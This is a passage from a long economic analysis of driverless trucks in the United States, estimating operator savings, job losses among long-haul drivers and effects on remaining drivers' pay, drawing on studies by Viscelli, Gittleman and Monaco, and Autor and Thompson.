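Two drivers taking turns can match that, and some carriers already move urgent freight this way. DTL specialises in these team runs and mostly carries fresh produce. A driverless truck would save it two drivers' wages on each trip, so it's not surprising that DTL signed early.

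However, the 11-hour limit explains less of the gap between human and driverless trucks than it seems to. In October 2025 Aurora told investors that its busiest truck had driven nearly 18,000 miles in a month, about twice the industry average (StatementDog, *Aurora Innovation Inc (AUR) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*). That implies the average truck covers about 108,000 miles a year, or 300 a day, which takes only five and a half hours of driving. The rest of the time goes on loading docks, repairs, nights and weekends. Even Aurora's busiest truck averaged only about 11 hours of driving a day. A driver working alone couldn't keep that up for a month, because most long-haul drivers must also stop driving once they have worked 70 hours in eight days. But 11 hours a day is still far from continuous driving, and a driverless truck still has to wait for someone to load it.

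The American Transportation Research Institute, the trucking industry's research body, surveys hauliers about their costs every year. It put the average cost of running a truck in 2024 at about $2.26 a mile, including about $1.00 for the driver's wages and benefits. Wage data give a lower figure for the driver. An average salary of $59,710 spread over 108,000 miles is 55 cents a mile, or about 70 cents if benefits add a quarter. Long-haul drivers tend to earn more than the average heavy truck driver, so the driver's cost on this lane is probably between 70 cents and $1.00 a mile.

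All the prices for driverless trucking come from the seller. Aurora is aiming to charge more than $2 a mile for a full service that includes the truck and insurance, according to CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026). For customers who own the truck and pay only for the driving, it is aiming for more than 85 cents a mile. Aurora plans to start moving customers to this second arrangement in 2027. Kodiak will also charge DTL by the mile, but neither company has published the fee.

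A haulier that owns its trucks can estimate its saving per mile as

**saving = d − s + F × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) − h/L**

Here *d* is the cost of the human driver per mile and *s* is the fee for the driving system. *F* is the part of the truck's yearly cost that doesn't depend on mileage, such as interest and parking, and *m₁* and *m₂* are the miles that a human-driven and a driverless truck cover in a year. If the driverless truck can't reach the customer, a local driver has to take the trailer to or from a transfer hub, a yard beside the motorway. These handovers add *h* to the cost of each trip, and *L* is the length of the lane.

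This example uses a driver cost of $1.00 a mile, a fee of 85 cents a mile, and an increase in the truck's annual mileage from 108,000 to 216,000. It also uses two invented figures, $20,000 for *F* and an extra $140 a trip for handovers. On the 1,000-mile lane, the haulier saves 15 cents a mile on the driver and 9 cents by spreading the truck's fixed costs over more miles, but loses 14 cents to handovers. The net saving is 10 cents a mile, or about 4% of the total cost. On the 240-mile run from Dallas to Houston, handovers cost 58 cents a mile, so the haulier loses 34 cents a mile overall.

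If the truck can drive from one customer's gate to another's, no handovers are needed and both lanes save 24 cents a mile. This is probably why Aurora has been working on deliveries straight to customers' sites. But if a human driver costs only 70 cents a mile, even gate-to-gate driverless trips lose 6 cents a mile. The case for driverless trucks therefore depends heavily on Aurora's fee, which the company can lower if it has to.

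Driverless equipment also makes the truck more expensive. If it added $50,000 (another invented figure) and lasted a million miles, it would cost 5 cents a mile. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that Aurora designed its latest hardware to last that long. Aurora expects this generation to cut hardware costs by more than half, and says the next one, due to enter production in the second half of 2027, will be cheaper still.

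Aurora still lost $270 million in the second quarter of 2026, on revenue of $2 million. Most of the loss was research and development, which would cost much less per truck in a fleet of thousands. But Aurora's operations used $225 million of cash that quarter, and it had nearly $1.2 billion left. At that rate the money would last until about the autumn of 2027, just as the cheaper hardware starts to arrive, so Aurora will probably have to raise more.

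### What could speed or slow the spread

California kept heavy driverless trucks off its public roads until April 2026, when it began to allow testing. Fong considers this a key change because it lets companies plan automated trips between Fort Worth and the warehouses east of Los Angeles, a major freight corridor. Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits in August, and in September Kodiak's trucks carried produce for DTL between Fresno and Los Angeles. Testing is still some way from commercial service without a driver.

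*California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that the Teamsters, the union that represents many American truck drivers, sued to have the California rules repealed only days before the state issued those permits. The union has also campaigned for laws requiring a trained human operator in every heavy automated truck. California's legislature passed such bills in 2023 and 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. Such a law would remove most of the economic case for automated trucks, because the haulier would pay for both the operator and the driving system.

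A bill from Vince Fong, a California congressman, would override state laws on driverless trucks and set national rules. By September it had become part of the Build America 250 Act, a large transport bill that Congress was still considering. The federal government has already removed one obstacle by allowing warning beacons on the cab. In October, *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reported that the government was planning how to move from limited deployments to broader use.

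Liability law could speed or slow the spread of driverless trucks. The Supreme Court has ruled that freight brokers, who match loads with carriers, can be liable for crashes by the carriers they book. C.H. Robinson, the largest broker, recently lost a $604 million case. Brokers now have a stronger reason to avoid small carriers with poor safety records, and this could help a driverless-truck developer that can document every mile. But they also have a reason to avoid anything a jury might consider experimental. Aurora carries the insurance itself when it supplies the whole service, but when the customer owns the truck, the two companies and their insurers have to settle who pays if the software makes a mistake.

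A shortage of drivers makes automation more attractive. Fong attributes the current shortage to stricter English tests and a federal crackdown on commercial licences for foreign nationals, and notes that drivers' wages have risen. If driverless trucks arrive while hauliers are struggling to hire, they will at first fill vacancies more often than they replace working drivers.

Bad weather limits driverless trucks less than it used to. By early 2026 Aurora said its trucks could drive without human help in rain, fog and heavy wind. The company was expanding that year across the Sunbelt, the warm southern states, so ice and snow remain a problem mainly for later routes.

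Replacing trucks will take longer. Driverless trucks need backup steering and brakes, which most trucks on the road lack, so the technology will spread mainly through new vehicles. Large carriers often keep a tractor for four or five years and then sell it to someone who runs it for many more. Americans buy roughly 250,000 new heavy trucks a year. Roush's target of 1,000 a year is 0.4% of that, so volume will depend on factory lines such as Paccar's and Volvo's. Once driverless trucks are common, though, fleets could replace them quickly, because a truck designed for a million miles wears out in less than five years at 216,000 miles a year.

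### When attrition runs out

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected 241,200 openings a year for heavy truck drivers, of which perhaps 10,000 come from growth in the number of jobs. The other 230,000 or so, equal to about 11% of the 2.06 million drivers employed, come from replacing people who retire or move to other work.

If every haulier stopped hiring and drivers kept leaving at this rate, the workforce would shrink by 44% in five years with no layoffs at all. Leaving aside growth in freight, layoffs become necessary when

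**T × k > q × N**

where *T* is the number of driverless trucks added in a year, *k* is the number of drivers whose work each one does, *q* is the share of drivers who leave each year and *N* is the number of drivers. A driverless truck that covers twice the usual distance does the work of about two drivers, so *k* is about 2. Hauliers would then have to add about 115,000 driverless trucks a year, nearly half of all new heavy trucks, before they ran out of departures.

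If Aurora met its target of 200 driverless trucks, they would do the work of about 400 drivers. That is fewer than the roughly 630 heavy truck drivers who leave the occupation on an average day.

This is reassuring about the next few years, but the threshold is probably too high. Many of the 230,000 leave for something better. If other jobs became scarce, for instance because AI was also reducing office work, fewer drivers would leave by choice. Retirement is a more dependable source of departures. About 31% of truck drivers are 55 or older, and if they retire evenly over 12 years, about 2.6% of the workforce will leave each year.

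Driverless trucks will also arrive first in long-haul driving, so it makes more sense to compare their numbers with departures among long-haul drivers than among all heavy truck drivers. The next table includes a hypothetical group of 500,000 long-haul drivers. The last column assumes the industry builds 1,000 driverless trucks in 2027 and doubles its output every year after.

| Drivers counted | Who leaves | Departures a year | Driverless trucks a year before layoffs | Year output passes this |
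|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2.06 million | Everyone who now leaves | 230,000 | 115,000 | 2034 |
| All 2.06 million | Only those who retire | 53,000 | 27,000 | 2032 |
| 500,000 long-haul | Same share as now | 55,000 | 28,000 | 2032 |
| 500,000 long-haul | Only those who retire | 13,000 | 6,500 | 2030 |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of almost 18, but production that doubles every year would cover that gap in four years. At that pace, the rate of attrition changes the date of the first layoffs by only a few years. At 30% annual growth, output doesn't pass even the lowest threshold until 2035.

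Outside forecasts fall between these cases. McKinsey, a consultancy, projects that 13% of heavy trucks on American roads will be self-driving by 2035, according to TribLive. Out of about three million heavy trucks, that would be nearly 400,000, or an average of about 43,000 a year from 2027. Attrition could absorb that if the effect were spread across the whole occupation, but not if it fell only on the 500,000 long-haul drivers. Most of the trucks would also come in the later years, when the pressure on drivers would be well above the average.

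Drivers could lose work even if no carrier dismissed anyone. In the late 2010s, annual driver turnover at large long-haul carriers was often about 90%, so such a carrier could switch to driverless trucks within a couple of years simply by not replacing drivers who left. But most of those drivers were moving to other carriers. If those carriers were also switching, the drivers would find no other job, and nobody would count them as laid off. National totals can also hide local losses. A few thousand driverless trucks on the roads between Texas and California might put drivers in El Paso out of work while carriers in Ohio were still short of staff.

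The US Department of Transportation ran a fuller version of this calculation in *Macroeconomic Impacts of Automated Driving Systems in Long-Haul Trucking*, published in January 2021. It compared different speeds of adoption using a model of the whole American economy, in which cheaper freight lowers prices and raises demand elsewhere. With slow adoption, ordinary turnover absorbed the whole fall in long-haul driving jobs, and hauliers laid nobody off. With fast adoption, turnover wasn't enough and some drivers lost their jobs. Total American employment still rose, by an average of 26,400 to 35,100 jobs a year over the simulated period.

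The simulations are nearly six years old. No company was hauling freight on American motorways with an empty cab when the department published them, so it had to assume adoption speeds instead of estimating them from real fleets. The layoff results also assume that drivers keep leaving for other work at about the usual rate, which was a safer assumption in 2021 than it is now. The extra jobs are spread across the whole economy, and a driver laid off in El Paso gets little benefit from a new job in another state that requires different skills.

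## Which trucking jobs could driverless trucks take?

Nobody knows exactly how many Americans are long-haul drivers, because the government's main job statistics don't separate them from other heavy truck drivers. Estimates of how many jobs driverless trucks could take therefore range from about 300,000 to over 3 million. The estimates differ mostly over which drivers to count, and much less over what the trucks can do.

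### From 3 million drivers to 450,000

In *Automation Isn’t About to Make Truckers Obsolete* (2019), Maury Gittleman and Kristen Monaco, who both worked at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, checked the claim that automation threatened millions of truckers. They argued that the number is too high because it counts the wrong workers, does not account for what drivers do besides drive, and treats local driving as if it were long-haul driving.

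The figure of 3 million, like Yang's 3.5 million, includes van drivers and driver/sales workers. Only 1.7 million of the 3 million drove heavy trucks in 2016. In Fleet Owner's *Fewer drivers risk losing jobs over truck automation, study says* (2019), Monaco said that some researchers had counted everyone with a commercial driver's licence. More than 10 million Americans have one, and many no longer drive for a living. Land Line's *Research undermines panic of automation displacing trucking jobs* reports that nearly two-thirds of heavy truck jobs require experience, compared with 27% of jobs driving light trucks and delivery vans.

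Gittleman and Monaco separated long-haul from local work using a 2002 government survey of how far trucks usually travel. About a quarter of heavy trucks worked on hauls of more than 200 miles, which suggested that driverless trucks might be able to do the jobs of about 450,000 drivers. Monaco declined to predict how many drivers would lose their jobs.

But a quarter of the trucks may not account for a quarter of the drivers. For-hire carriers, which haul other companies' goods, had about 36% of the heavy trucks in the survey but employed about 49% of the drivers, and their trucks were much more likely to travel long distances. *Evaluating the impact of automation in long-haul trucking in the United States* (Nassios, Waschik and colleagues, 2020) classed 51.5% of for-hire drivers and 8.1% of companies' in-house drivers as long-haul, or about 528,000 long-haul drivers in total.

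The number of heavy truck drivers has since grown to 2.06 million. A quarter of that is 515,000, while the method that treats employers separately gives about 605,000 if the mix of employers hasn't changed. Both figures rely on a survey from 2002, before online shopping changed where companies keep their stock and how far they ship it.

### What drivers do besides drive

More than 80% of tractor-trailer jobs require medium or heavy physical strength, mainly because drivers load and unload, according to Land Line. Gittleman and Monaco argue that machines are far from being able to do many of the tasks drivers do besides driving. But a trucking company can use driverless trucks without automating those tasks, as long as someone at either end of the trip can do them. The tasks that protect a driver's job are those that must be done during the trip.

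| Task | Can a machine do it? | Can someone at a yard or warehouse do it? | Does it need a person on the truck? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the truck | Partly, with sensors | Yes, before departure | Only if a fault develops on the way |
| Securing the load | Rarely | Yes | Sometimes, if the load is open |
| Loading and unloading | For some boxed goods | Yes | No |
| Coupling trailers and refuelling | Partly | Yes | No |
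| Logs and delivery papers | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Backing into a dock | At some sites | Yes, with a yard tractor | No |
| Dealing with customers | Partly | Yes, at large warehouses | Often, at shops and small sites |
| Fitting snow chains | No | No | Yes, unless a crew waits at the pass |

Sensors can detect a soft tyre or an unbalanced load, but somebody still has to fix it. Driverless trucks would need less paperwork, since there would be no driver's hours to log.

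How much attention a load needs on the road depends heavily on the type of freight. American rules require drivers to check their cargo within the first 50 miles and then at least every 150 miles or three hours, but they exempt sealed trailers that the driver has orders not to open. A sealed trailer of breakfast cereal can therefore travel all day without anyone looking inside, while a flatbed carrying steel pipe needs someone to tighten the straps. The consultancy ACT Research points out that fitting snow chains also can't wait until the truck arrives.

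Breakdowns are less of an obstacle to driverless trucks than researchers expected before they interviewed five truck drivers for a study published in 2022. The drivers said they fixed small things, such as a broken headlight, and called for help with anything else, often because their employers preferred it. A driverless truck could call for help too. Five drivers are a tiny sample, however, and the researchers found them through trucking podcasts and YouTube channels. Theft may be a bigger worry, since a driverless truck that breaks down leaves its cargo unattended.

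The argument from non-driving tasks also assumes that freight companies will keep organising the work as they do now. *Driverless?* (Viscelli, 2018) calls this assumption the "Jetsons Fallacy", after a 1960s cartoon about a family who have flying cars and a robot maid but otherwise live like an idealised 1950s family. Its example is Walmart, which placed its distribution centres so that a driver could reach the surrounding shops and return within a day. Driverless trucks wouldn't have to stop while a driver sleeps, so they could travel twice as far in a day, and Walmart might close some centres and spread out the rest. It could also redesign loading docks and paperwork to suit them.

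So these tasks probably protect fewer drivers than Gittleman and Monaco suggest. Nassios and colleagues cite a McKinsey estimate that machines could take over at most 81.4% of a heavy truck driver's work time. If 100 long-haul drivers each spend a fifth of their time on tasks that still need a person, those tasks add up to 20 full-time jobs. The other 80 jobs could disappear, and the 20 that remain may be in a yard hundreds of miles from where the drivers live.

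Reorganising is easiest for large companies that send the same kind of trailer between the same warehouses every day. A small builder's merchant has no dock staff to take over the driver's other tasks, and a haulier that moves odd-shaped machinery needs someone who knows how to tie it down.

### From door to door through two transfer hubs

In the transfer-hub model, driverless trucks do the motorway driving and people do the rest. Suppose a factory sends a trailer of paper towels to a warehouse 500 miles away, the average haul Viscelli gives for carriers using ordinary box trailers.

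1. A local driver collects the loaded trailer at the factory, takes it to a hub beside the motorway and leaves it there.
2. A hub worker inspects the trailer, couples it to a fuelled driverless tractor and sends it off.
3. The truck drives about 450 miles to a second hub, which takes around nine hours.
4. Another local driver takes the trailer to the warehouse, backs it into the dock and gets a signature, then ideally brings another trailer back to the hub.

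The local drivers sleep at home, and nobody needs to spend nine hours on the motorway.

The model works badly when the local trips are long compared with the motorway trip. If a factory is 60 miles from the nearest hub and the local driver returns without a trailer, the driver covers 120 miles, half the distance the driverless truck was supposed to save on a 240-mile lane like Dallas to Houston. The model also needs enough traffic to keep the hubs busy, and a local driver who is free when the trailer arrives. A snowstorm could leave dozens of trailers stuck at a hub with no long-haul drivers to move them.

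Viscelli considered the transfer hub the most likely of six possible ways to use automated trucks. In another, a driver leads a convoy of trucks with empty cabs, much as Pony.ai has since tested in China. He preferred this for workers because the remaining long-haul jobs, though fewer, would be more skilled and probably better paid. In a third, the driver sleeps in the back while the truck drives itself on the motorway. He thought this could exhaust drivers, who would wake up to load, unload and drive in town at all hours. A truck that drives all the way from one company's gate to another's would be the worst for employment, since it would need no local drivers either.

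### Viscelli's 294,000 jobs

Viscelli spent about a year interviewing engineers, trucking companies, drivers and union representatives. He then looked for parts of the industry with long stretches of motorway driving, few other tasks, large customers and carriers that could afford the technology. He identified full-truckload carriers, which fill a trailer with one customer's goods, and the long-distance routes of less-than-truckload and parcel companies. Less-than-truckload companies combine small shipments at a terminal, drive them to another terminal and split them up for delivery.

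No data showed how many drivers did this work, so he estimated the number from revenue:

**drivers at risk = revenue of large carriers ÷ revenue per driver × share who drive long distances**

Large carriers earned $30.5 billion from ordinary full-truckload freight. He divided this by $174,000, his estimate of revenue per driver based on companies that hauled only that kind of freight, and counted all of the resulting 175,000 drivers as long-distance. For less-than-truckload carriers, he divided $33.7 billion by $266,000 per driver to get about 127,000 drivers, and assumed that 40% of them drove between terminals. He estimated the parcel jobs from the number of tractors that UPS and FedEx owned.

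| Work at risk | Jobs | Average annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| Full truckload, ordinary trailers | 175,000 | $46,641 |
| Full truckload, refrigerated trailers | 36,000 | $53,690 |
| Less-than-truckload, between terminals | 51,000 | $69,208 |
| Parcels, between terminals | 32,000 | $59,660 |
| Total | 294,000 | |

The pay figures come from a 2014 industry survey, except the parcel figure, which comes from 2017 government data. The jobs at risk include some of the best in trucking, and 83,000 of them are at less-than-truckload and parcel companies, where many drivers have union contracts. Annual turnover was about 7% at less-than-truckload carriers, compared with 95% at large full-truckload carriers. One large full-truckload carrier lost half its new drivers within about six months.

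Many full-truckload drivers would therefore have left their jobs anyway, while drivers at less-than-truckload companies may have expected to stay until retirement. But less-than-truckload drivers are older, with a median age of 49, so many could retire before driverless trucks become common. Some full-truckload drivers also make a career of the job, and Viscelli worried about those in rural areas with few other well-paid jobs.

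The total of 294,000 may be too low because it covers only large carriers. Viscelli doubted that small ones could afford driverless trucks or the expertise to run them, and expected many to cut wages or go out of business as their larger rivals became cheaper. The estimate leaves out the drivers who would lose pay or jobs this way. Aurora has also sold driverless haulage as a full service that includes the truck, which removes much of the cost that Viscelli thought would keep small companies out.

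The share of less-than-truckload drivers who work between terminals is also uncertain. Viscelli heard figures from about 20% to 45%, which would put about 25,000 to 57,000 of these jobs at risk.

He expected new local jobs to replace the lost ones, and possibly outnumber them, with more than 100,000 around the hubs and many more in home delivery. He expected the new jobs to be much worse, based on the conditions of drivers who haul containers to and from seaports. More than 80% of port drivers worked as independent contractors, often paying for their own trucks, and earned an average of $28,783 a year before tax. Port drivers with an employer earned $35,000.

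A full-truckload driver earning $46,641 a year who moved to a job like this would lose a quarter of that pay as an employee, or 38% as a contractor. Much of the drop would come from working fewer hours. Viscelli reports that many long-haul drivers work 80 hours a week, including unpaid waiting, while port drivers average 59. At those hours, over 50 weeks a year, the long-haul driver and the port employee would both earn about $12 an hour. The port employee would work 21 fewer hours a week and earn nearly $12,000 less a year.

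Less-than-truckload drivers might not have to take port work. Those who moved to local collection and delivery at the same company would earn about $9,600 (14%) less a year. The comparison with ports is also only an analogy. Anyone with a cheap old truck can compete for short trips, which is a good reason to expect low pay, but a large carrier that runs a hub could employ its own drivers.

### Counting hours instead of drivers

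The researchers who ran the 2022 interviews also estimated how much long-haul work takes place on motorways. They took nearly 1.5 million truck shipments of over 150 miles from a 2017 federal survey, used Google Maps to find likely routes and classed any stretch with an average speed of at least 50 miles an hour as motorway. They then calculated how many hours a driver would need for each part of the trip, including legally required rest.

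If driverless trucks worked on every American motorway in all weather, they could take over up to 94% of these operator-hours. The figure is much lower if they can't:

| Where and when driverless trucks can run | Share of long-haul operator-hours |
|---|---|
| Southern states only | 10% |
| Also all other states from April to September | Over half |
| Also trips of more than 500 miles all year | A further 33 percentage points |
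| All long-haul routes in all weather | 94% |

The summer scenario probably overstates how many jobs would be lost. A carrier in Minnesota that used driverless trucks only from April to September would still need its drivers in January, and few experienced drivers would wait six months without pay. The carrier might keep its drivers all year or pay more for seasonal work.

The 94% figure also leaves out time spent at loading docks. Viscelli thought driving might take up only about half of the working time in many of the jobs most at risk. If so, a truck that took over nearly all of the driving could still leave about half of the work.

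The researchers were more pessimistic than Viscelli about new local jobs. They calculated that even if demand for trucking rose by 50%, the extra local driving would offset only about 5 of the 94 percentage points, because nearly all the hours in a long trip are spent on the motorway. Part of the difference is that Viscelli also counted home-delivery jobs created by online shopping. Many of those jobs would exist without driverless trucks, and a displaced long-haul driver would have to compete for them with anyone who can drive a van.

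Nearly all the drivers interviewed disliked the idea of local work. Carriers usually pay full-truckload drivers by the mile and often pay nothing for waiting, so a driver who makes more short trips spends more of the day unpaid. One driver also didn't want to move closer to a city.

### Turning hours into jobs

The hours can be converted into jobs with the formula

**jobs lost = N × [1 − (1 + g) × (1 − f × c)]**

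Here *N* is the number of long-haul drivers, *f* is the share of their working time spent driving, *c* is the share of that driving that the trucks can take over, and *g* is the resulting growth in freight. The formula assumes that everyone works the same hours as before and that the other tasks take as long as they do now.

If 450,000 drivers spend 80% of their working time driving, and driverless trucks take over 94% of that driving while freight stays the same, the trucks would do 0.80 × 0.94 = 75% of the drivers' work. That is equivalent to about 338,000 jobs. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

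| Assumption changed | Jobs lost |
|---|---|
| None | 338,000 |
| 294,000 long-haul drivers | 221,000 |
| 528,000 long-haul drivers | 397,000 |
| Driving takes half of working time | 212,000 |
| Freight grows by 50% | 283,000 |
| Trucks run only in southern states | 36,000 |

The size of the loss depends most on where the trucks can run. Limiting them to the south cuts the loss by almost 90%, while none of the other changes cuts it by more than about 40%. Someone who accepts all of Gittleman and Monaco's corrections could therefore still expect either a small loss or a very large one, depending on how well the trucks will handle northern winters.

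These are net losses, so more drivers than this would have to change jobs. In the first row, about 112,000 jobs' worth of work remains, close to the number Viscelli expected around the hubs. But this work would be in yards and on local roads, so nearly all 450,000 drivers would lose their current jobs, and about a quarter could move into the jobs that remained.

### The forecasts and the routes of 2026

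Aurora's routes so far are all in the south, so the researchers were right to expect that region to come first. Viscelli also expected the first regular services to run on Interstate 10 in the south-west, three to seven years after his 2018 report, with several thousand trucks by 2028. He called this the fastest realistic schedule. Aurora launched in 2025, within his range, but had only 25 trucks in July 2026.

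The limit of 36,000 jobs for southern states is also close to the roughly 33,000 ordinary trucks needed to carry all the traffic on Aurora's announced routes. That traffic is probably a better guide to the jobs at risk over the next few years than any national total, although Aurora would have to win all of it to replace that many drivers.

Kodiak's sand haulage in the Permian Basin, an early use of driverless trucks, falls outside Viscelli's 294,000 jobs because it is specialised work. But one customer controls much of the operation, so it can arrange the loading and inspections to suit the trucks. Viscelli had noted that automated vehicles already worked profitably in mines and seaports, but he didn't count similar jobs.

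The assumption that people would keep doing the local driving now looks the weakest. Driverless taxis already drive reliably on local streets, which most of the experts Viscelli interviewed thought was still decades away, and Aurora is working on gate-to-gate deliveries. If trucks can reach most warehouses near a motorway by themselves, people will still load and inspect them, but displaced long-haul drivers will have far fewer trips to and from hubs to take over.

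## What would happen to the pay of the drivers who remain?

If driverless trucks took over nearly all long-haul work, about 1.6 million Americans would still drive heavy trucks on other trips. They might earn less than they do now, depending partly on whether machines took over the easy or the hard part of trucking.

### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

In 1980, accounting clerks and inventory clerks in the United States both did a lot of routine record-keeping that computers later took over. By 2018, after adjusting for inflation, accounting clerks' average pay had risen from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour, while their number had fallen from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks' pay had fallen from $14.30 to $12.43, but their number had nearly tripled.

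Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, trace the difference in pay between accounting and inventory clerks to the tasks that computers did not take over. Software did much of the simple bookkeeping and left accounting clerks with problems that take training to solve. Fewer people could do the job, so employers paid more. In inventory work, software took over harder tasks, such as calculating prices, and left counting stock and filling shelves. Nearly anyone can do those, so more people entered the job and pay fell.

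In Autor and Thompson's model, everyone in an occupation must be able to do every task that machines haven't taken over. A worker who can do a hard task can also do the easier ones, so the hardest remaining task determines who can enter. Suppose we give checking tyres an invented difficulty score of 0, motorway driving 3 and backing into a tight dock 5. If machines take over motorway driving, drivers still have to back into the dock, so people who can't do that still can't enter. Each driver gets more freight moved per hour of work because a machine cheaply does the motorway stretch, so pay rises.

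If machines can then dock the truck too, the hardest remaining task is checking tyres. Anyone can now do the job, so its pay drops to the level of other jobs that need no expertise. In the model, a worker's pay can therefore rise as automation advances and then fall suddenly when machines take over the last difficult task.

To test the theory, Autor and Thompson compared government descriptions of the tasks in 303 occupations in 1977 and 2018. They scored each task's expertise by its vocabulary. A description with rare, specialized words, such as "conduit" for electricians, scores higher than one in everyday language. They identified which tasks had disappeared and which were new by using software that compares the meaning of texts. The method has some odd results, such as low scores for executives whose tasks the government describes in vague phrases like "improve efficiency". But occupations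 with higher scores pay more, even when their workers have the same level of education.

The estimates for 1980 to 2018 allow for expertise and the number of tasks at the same time:

| Change in an occupation | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | 1.8% higher | 5.1% lower |
| Number of tasks rises by 10% | 3.3% higher | 14% higher |

One standard deviation is about three-quarters of the gap between proofreaders and electricians.

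These are correlations, so Autor and Thompson also tried to isolate the effect of automation. For each occupation, they calculated how the average expertise of its 1977 tasks would change if all the routine ones disappeared. Pay rose where the routine tasks had been the easy part of the job and fell where they had been the hard part. The employment result was weaker, and became clear only when they left out four occupations that had shrunk drastically, including telephone operators and textile machine operators. Those occupations don't fit the model, which assumes that every occupation keeps some tasks that machines can't do. The same could happen to truck drivers, because a machine that does most of a job can eliminate it even if the remaining tasks are difficult.

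The estimates are also a better guide to whether drivers' pay would rise or fall than to how much it would change, because the method gives every task the same weight. Motorway driving takes up most of a long-haul driver's day, but if it were one of 25 tasks (an invented number), losing it would cut the number of tasks by only 4%. The estimates would then predict about 1% lower pay and 6% fewer jobs. Autor and Thompson call their evidence "illustrative rather than definitive".

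### Is the motorway the easy part?

Some truckers have rare skills. A reader of the economist John Cochrane's blog described a brother who hauls glass and tile from Wisconsin to building sites in New York and San Francisco, and can manoeuvre an 18-wheel flatbed into Times Square. If automated trucks did the motorway driving and people like him handled the building sites, the remaining drivers would resemble accounting clerks.

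Automating motorway driving wouldn't at first reduce the number of people who could do the remaining work, such as docking, because most long-haul drivers already have the licence and have been backing into docks for years. Those skills could become scarce only later, as older drivers retired and fewer beginners replaced them.

Many beginners learn the trade in long-haul jobs at large carriers. If automation removed those jobs, experienced drivers might be in short supply ten years later and could ask for more pay. Hauliers and their insurers have good reason to prefer experienced drivers, because those with less than three years' experience are 47% more likely to be in a collision, according to American Compass' *How deregulation of trucking has failed truckers—and everyone else*, an opinion essay by a trucker. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, see a similar problem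 for junior programmers, whose first tasks AI can now do. They expect apprenticeships and similar schemes to fill the gap eventually.

Long-haul driving also requires a willingness to spend weeks away from home. Far more people would consider truck driving if they could sleep at home. Cochrane mentions an Uber driver who had just quit long-haul trucking and earned a bit less, but saw his family every night. Other workers might accept slightly lower pay to be home by taking local trucking jobs, and the extra applicants would hold down pay for those jobs.

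For drivers who switch to local work, better conditions would make up for part of that lower pay. Employers have to pay more for unpleasant work, and economists call the extra a compensating differential. A driver who would give up $4,000 a year to be home every night, and whose pay falls by $5,000 after switching, is about $1,000 worse off. A driver who already did local work and takes the same cut is $5,000 worse off.

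The commercial licence still limits competition. Anyone who takes a tractor-trailer from a transfer hub to a warehouse needs one, so local trucking wouldn't become as easy to enter as inventory work. This protection lasts only while people do the local driving. If trucks drive themselves from gate to gate, as Aurora's are starting to do, much of the remaining work will be loading and inspection, which requires no licence. Pay could then fall as suddenly as in the model.

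Amazon's warehouses may be going through these stages in the opposite order. Autor and Thompson describe how inventory software first took over much of the thinking, leading one undercover worker to say in 2013 that "we are machines, we are robots". Amazon now wants robots to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs over the coming decades. Far fewer jobs would remain, but they could become more technical and better paid.

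### What happened to taxi drivers

The closest evidence on drivers comes from taxis, where software has taken over part of a driver's expertise without taking the wheel.

In December 2019 a technology company let taxi drivers in Yokohama try an app called AI Navi for free. The app predicts where passengers will be and suggests a route to find them, which experienced drivers otherwise have to judge for themselves. *AI, Skill, and Productivity* (Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2022) analysed 62,309 searches for passengers by 520 drivers, and measured each driver's skill by how quickly the driver had found passengers in the previous two months.

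Drivers chose when to use the app rather than being assigned it at random. They used it in only 5% of searches, and 61% of drivers never used it. They also tended to use it when passengers were scarce, so searches with the app averaged 15.6 minutes, against 11.7 without it. Kanazawa and colleagues therefore compared each driver's searches with and without the app, allowing for the district, date and hour. On that basis, the app shortened searches by 5%. Less skilled drivers saved 7% and highly skilled drivers saved almost no time, which narrowed the productivity gap between them by 14%.

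Kanazawa and colleagues measured search time, not pay, but their figures allow a rough estimate of the effect on pay. Searching took up 58% of working time, so cutting it by 7% frees about 4% of a less skilled driver's day. Taxi firms in Yokohama usually pay drivers a fixed share of their fares, so a driver who used that time to take more passengers would earn about 4% more. But the gain would probably be smaller if every taxi used the app, because drivers would partly be taking passengers from each other.

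Japan didn't allow ride-hailing services like Uber at the time, so the app helped existing drivers without bringing in new ones. In the United States, Uber let people carry passengers in their own cars, usually without the permits that cities required of taxis. With navigation apps, they didn't need to know the streets either.

Berger, Chen and Frey (2017), in *Drivers of Disruption?*, studied how Uber affected taxi drivers in the 50 largest American metropolitan areas from 2009 to 2015. Uber reached these areas in different years, so the researchers could compare places where it had arrived with places where it hadn't. Frey had earlier estimated that machines could take over truck driving.

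Hourly earnings fell by about 10% among drivers who worked for an employer. This estimate drops to 8%, and is no longer statistically significant, if the analysis allows each city its own trend. Berger and colleagues found no sign that employment fell. They estimate that total hours rose by 8%, but the margin of error runs from a 6% fall to a 24% rise. Self-employed drivers seem to have worked much more and earned about 10% more an hour, though these estimates are even less certain. Many of the self-employed were probably Uber drivers, so steady employment doesn't show that the original taxi drivers kept their jobs.

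Employed drivers earned less per hour, with no sign of fewer jobs, which fits what the expertise theory predicts when a job gets easier to enter. But Uber removed legal barriers at the same time as apps removed the need for local knowledge, and comparing cities with and without Uber can't separate the two effects.

As long as local driving requires a commercial licence, truckers are in a position closer to that of taxi drivers in Yokohama than to that of taxi drivers in America. But neither case involved a technology that removes most of the driving. More people carried passengers after Uber arrived, whereas driverless trucks would leave fewer hours of work for a similar number of drivers unless freight grew enormously.

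### How much would freight have to grow?

In a 2018 blog post, Cochrane argued that it might grow enough. Automation lowers costs, so trucking would expand, and local drivers would have more trailers to take to and from the motorway. Businesses that depend on trucks would expand too and hire people of their own. He didn't estimate how much freight would grow, but it's easy to calculate how much would be needed:

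**human hours after ÷ human hours before = (1 − s) × (1 − x)^(−e)**

Here *s* is the share of human work per load that driverless trucks take over and *x* is the fall in the price of freight. The elasticity, *e*, measures how strongly freight responds to its price. With an elasticity of 1, a 1% price cut brings about 1% more freight. Human hours stay the same when

**e = ln(1 − s) ÷ ln(1 − x)**

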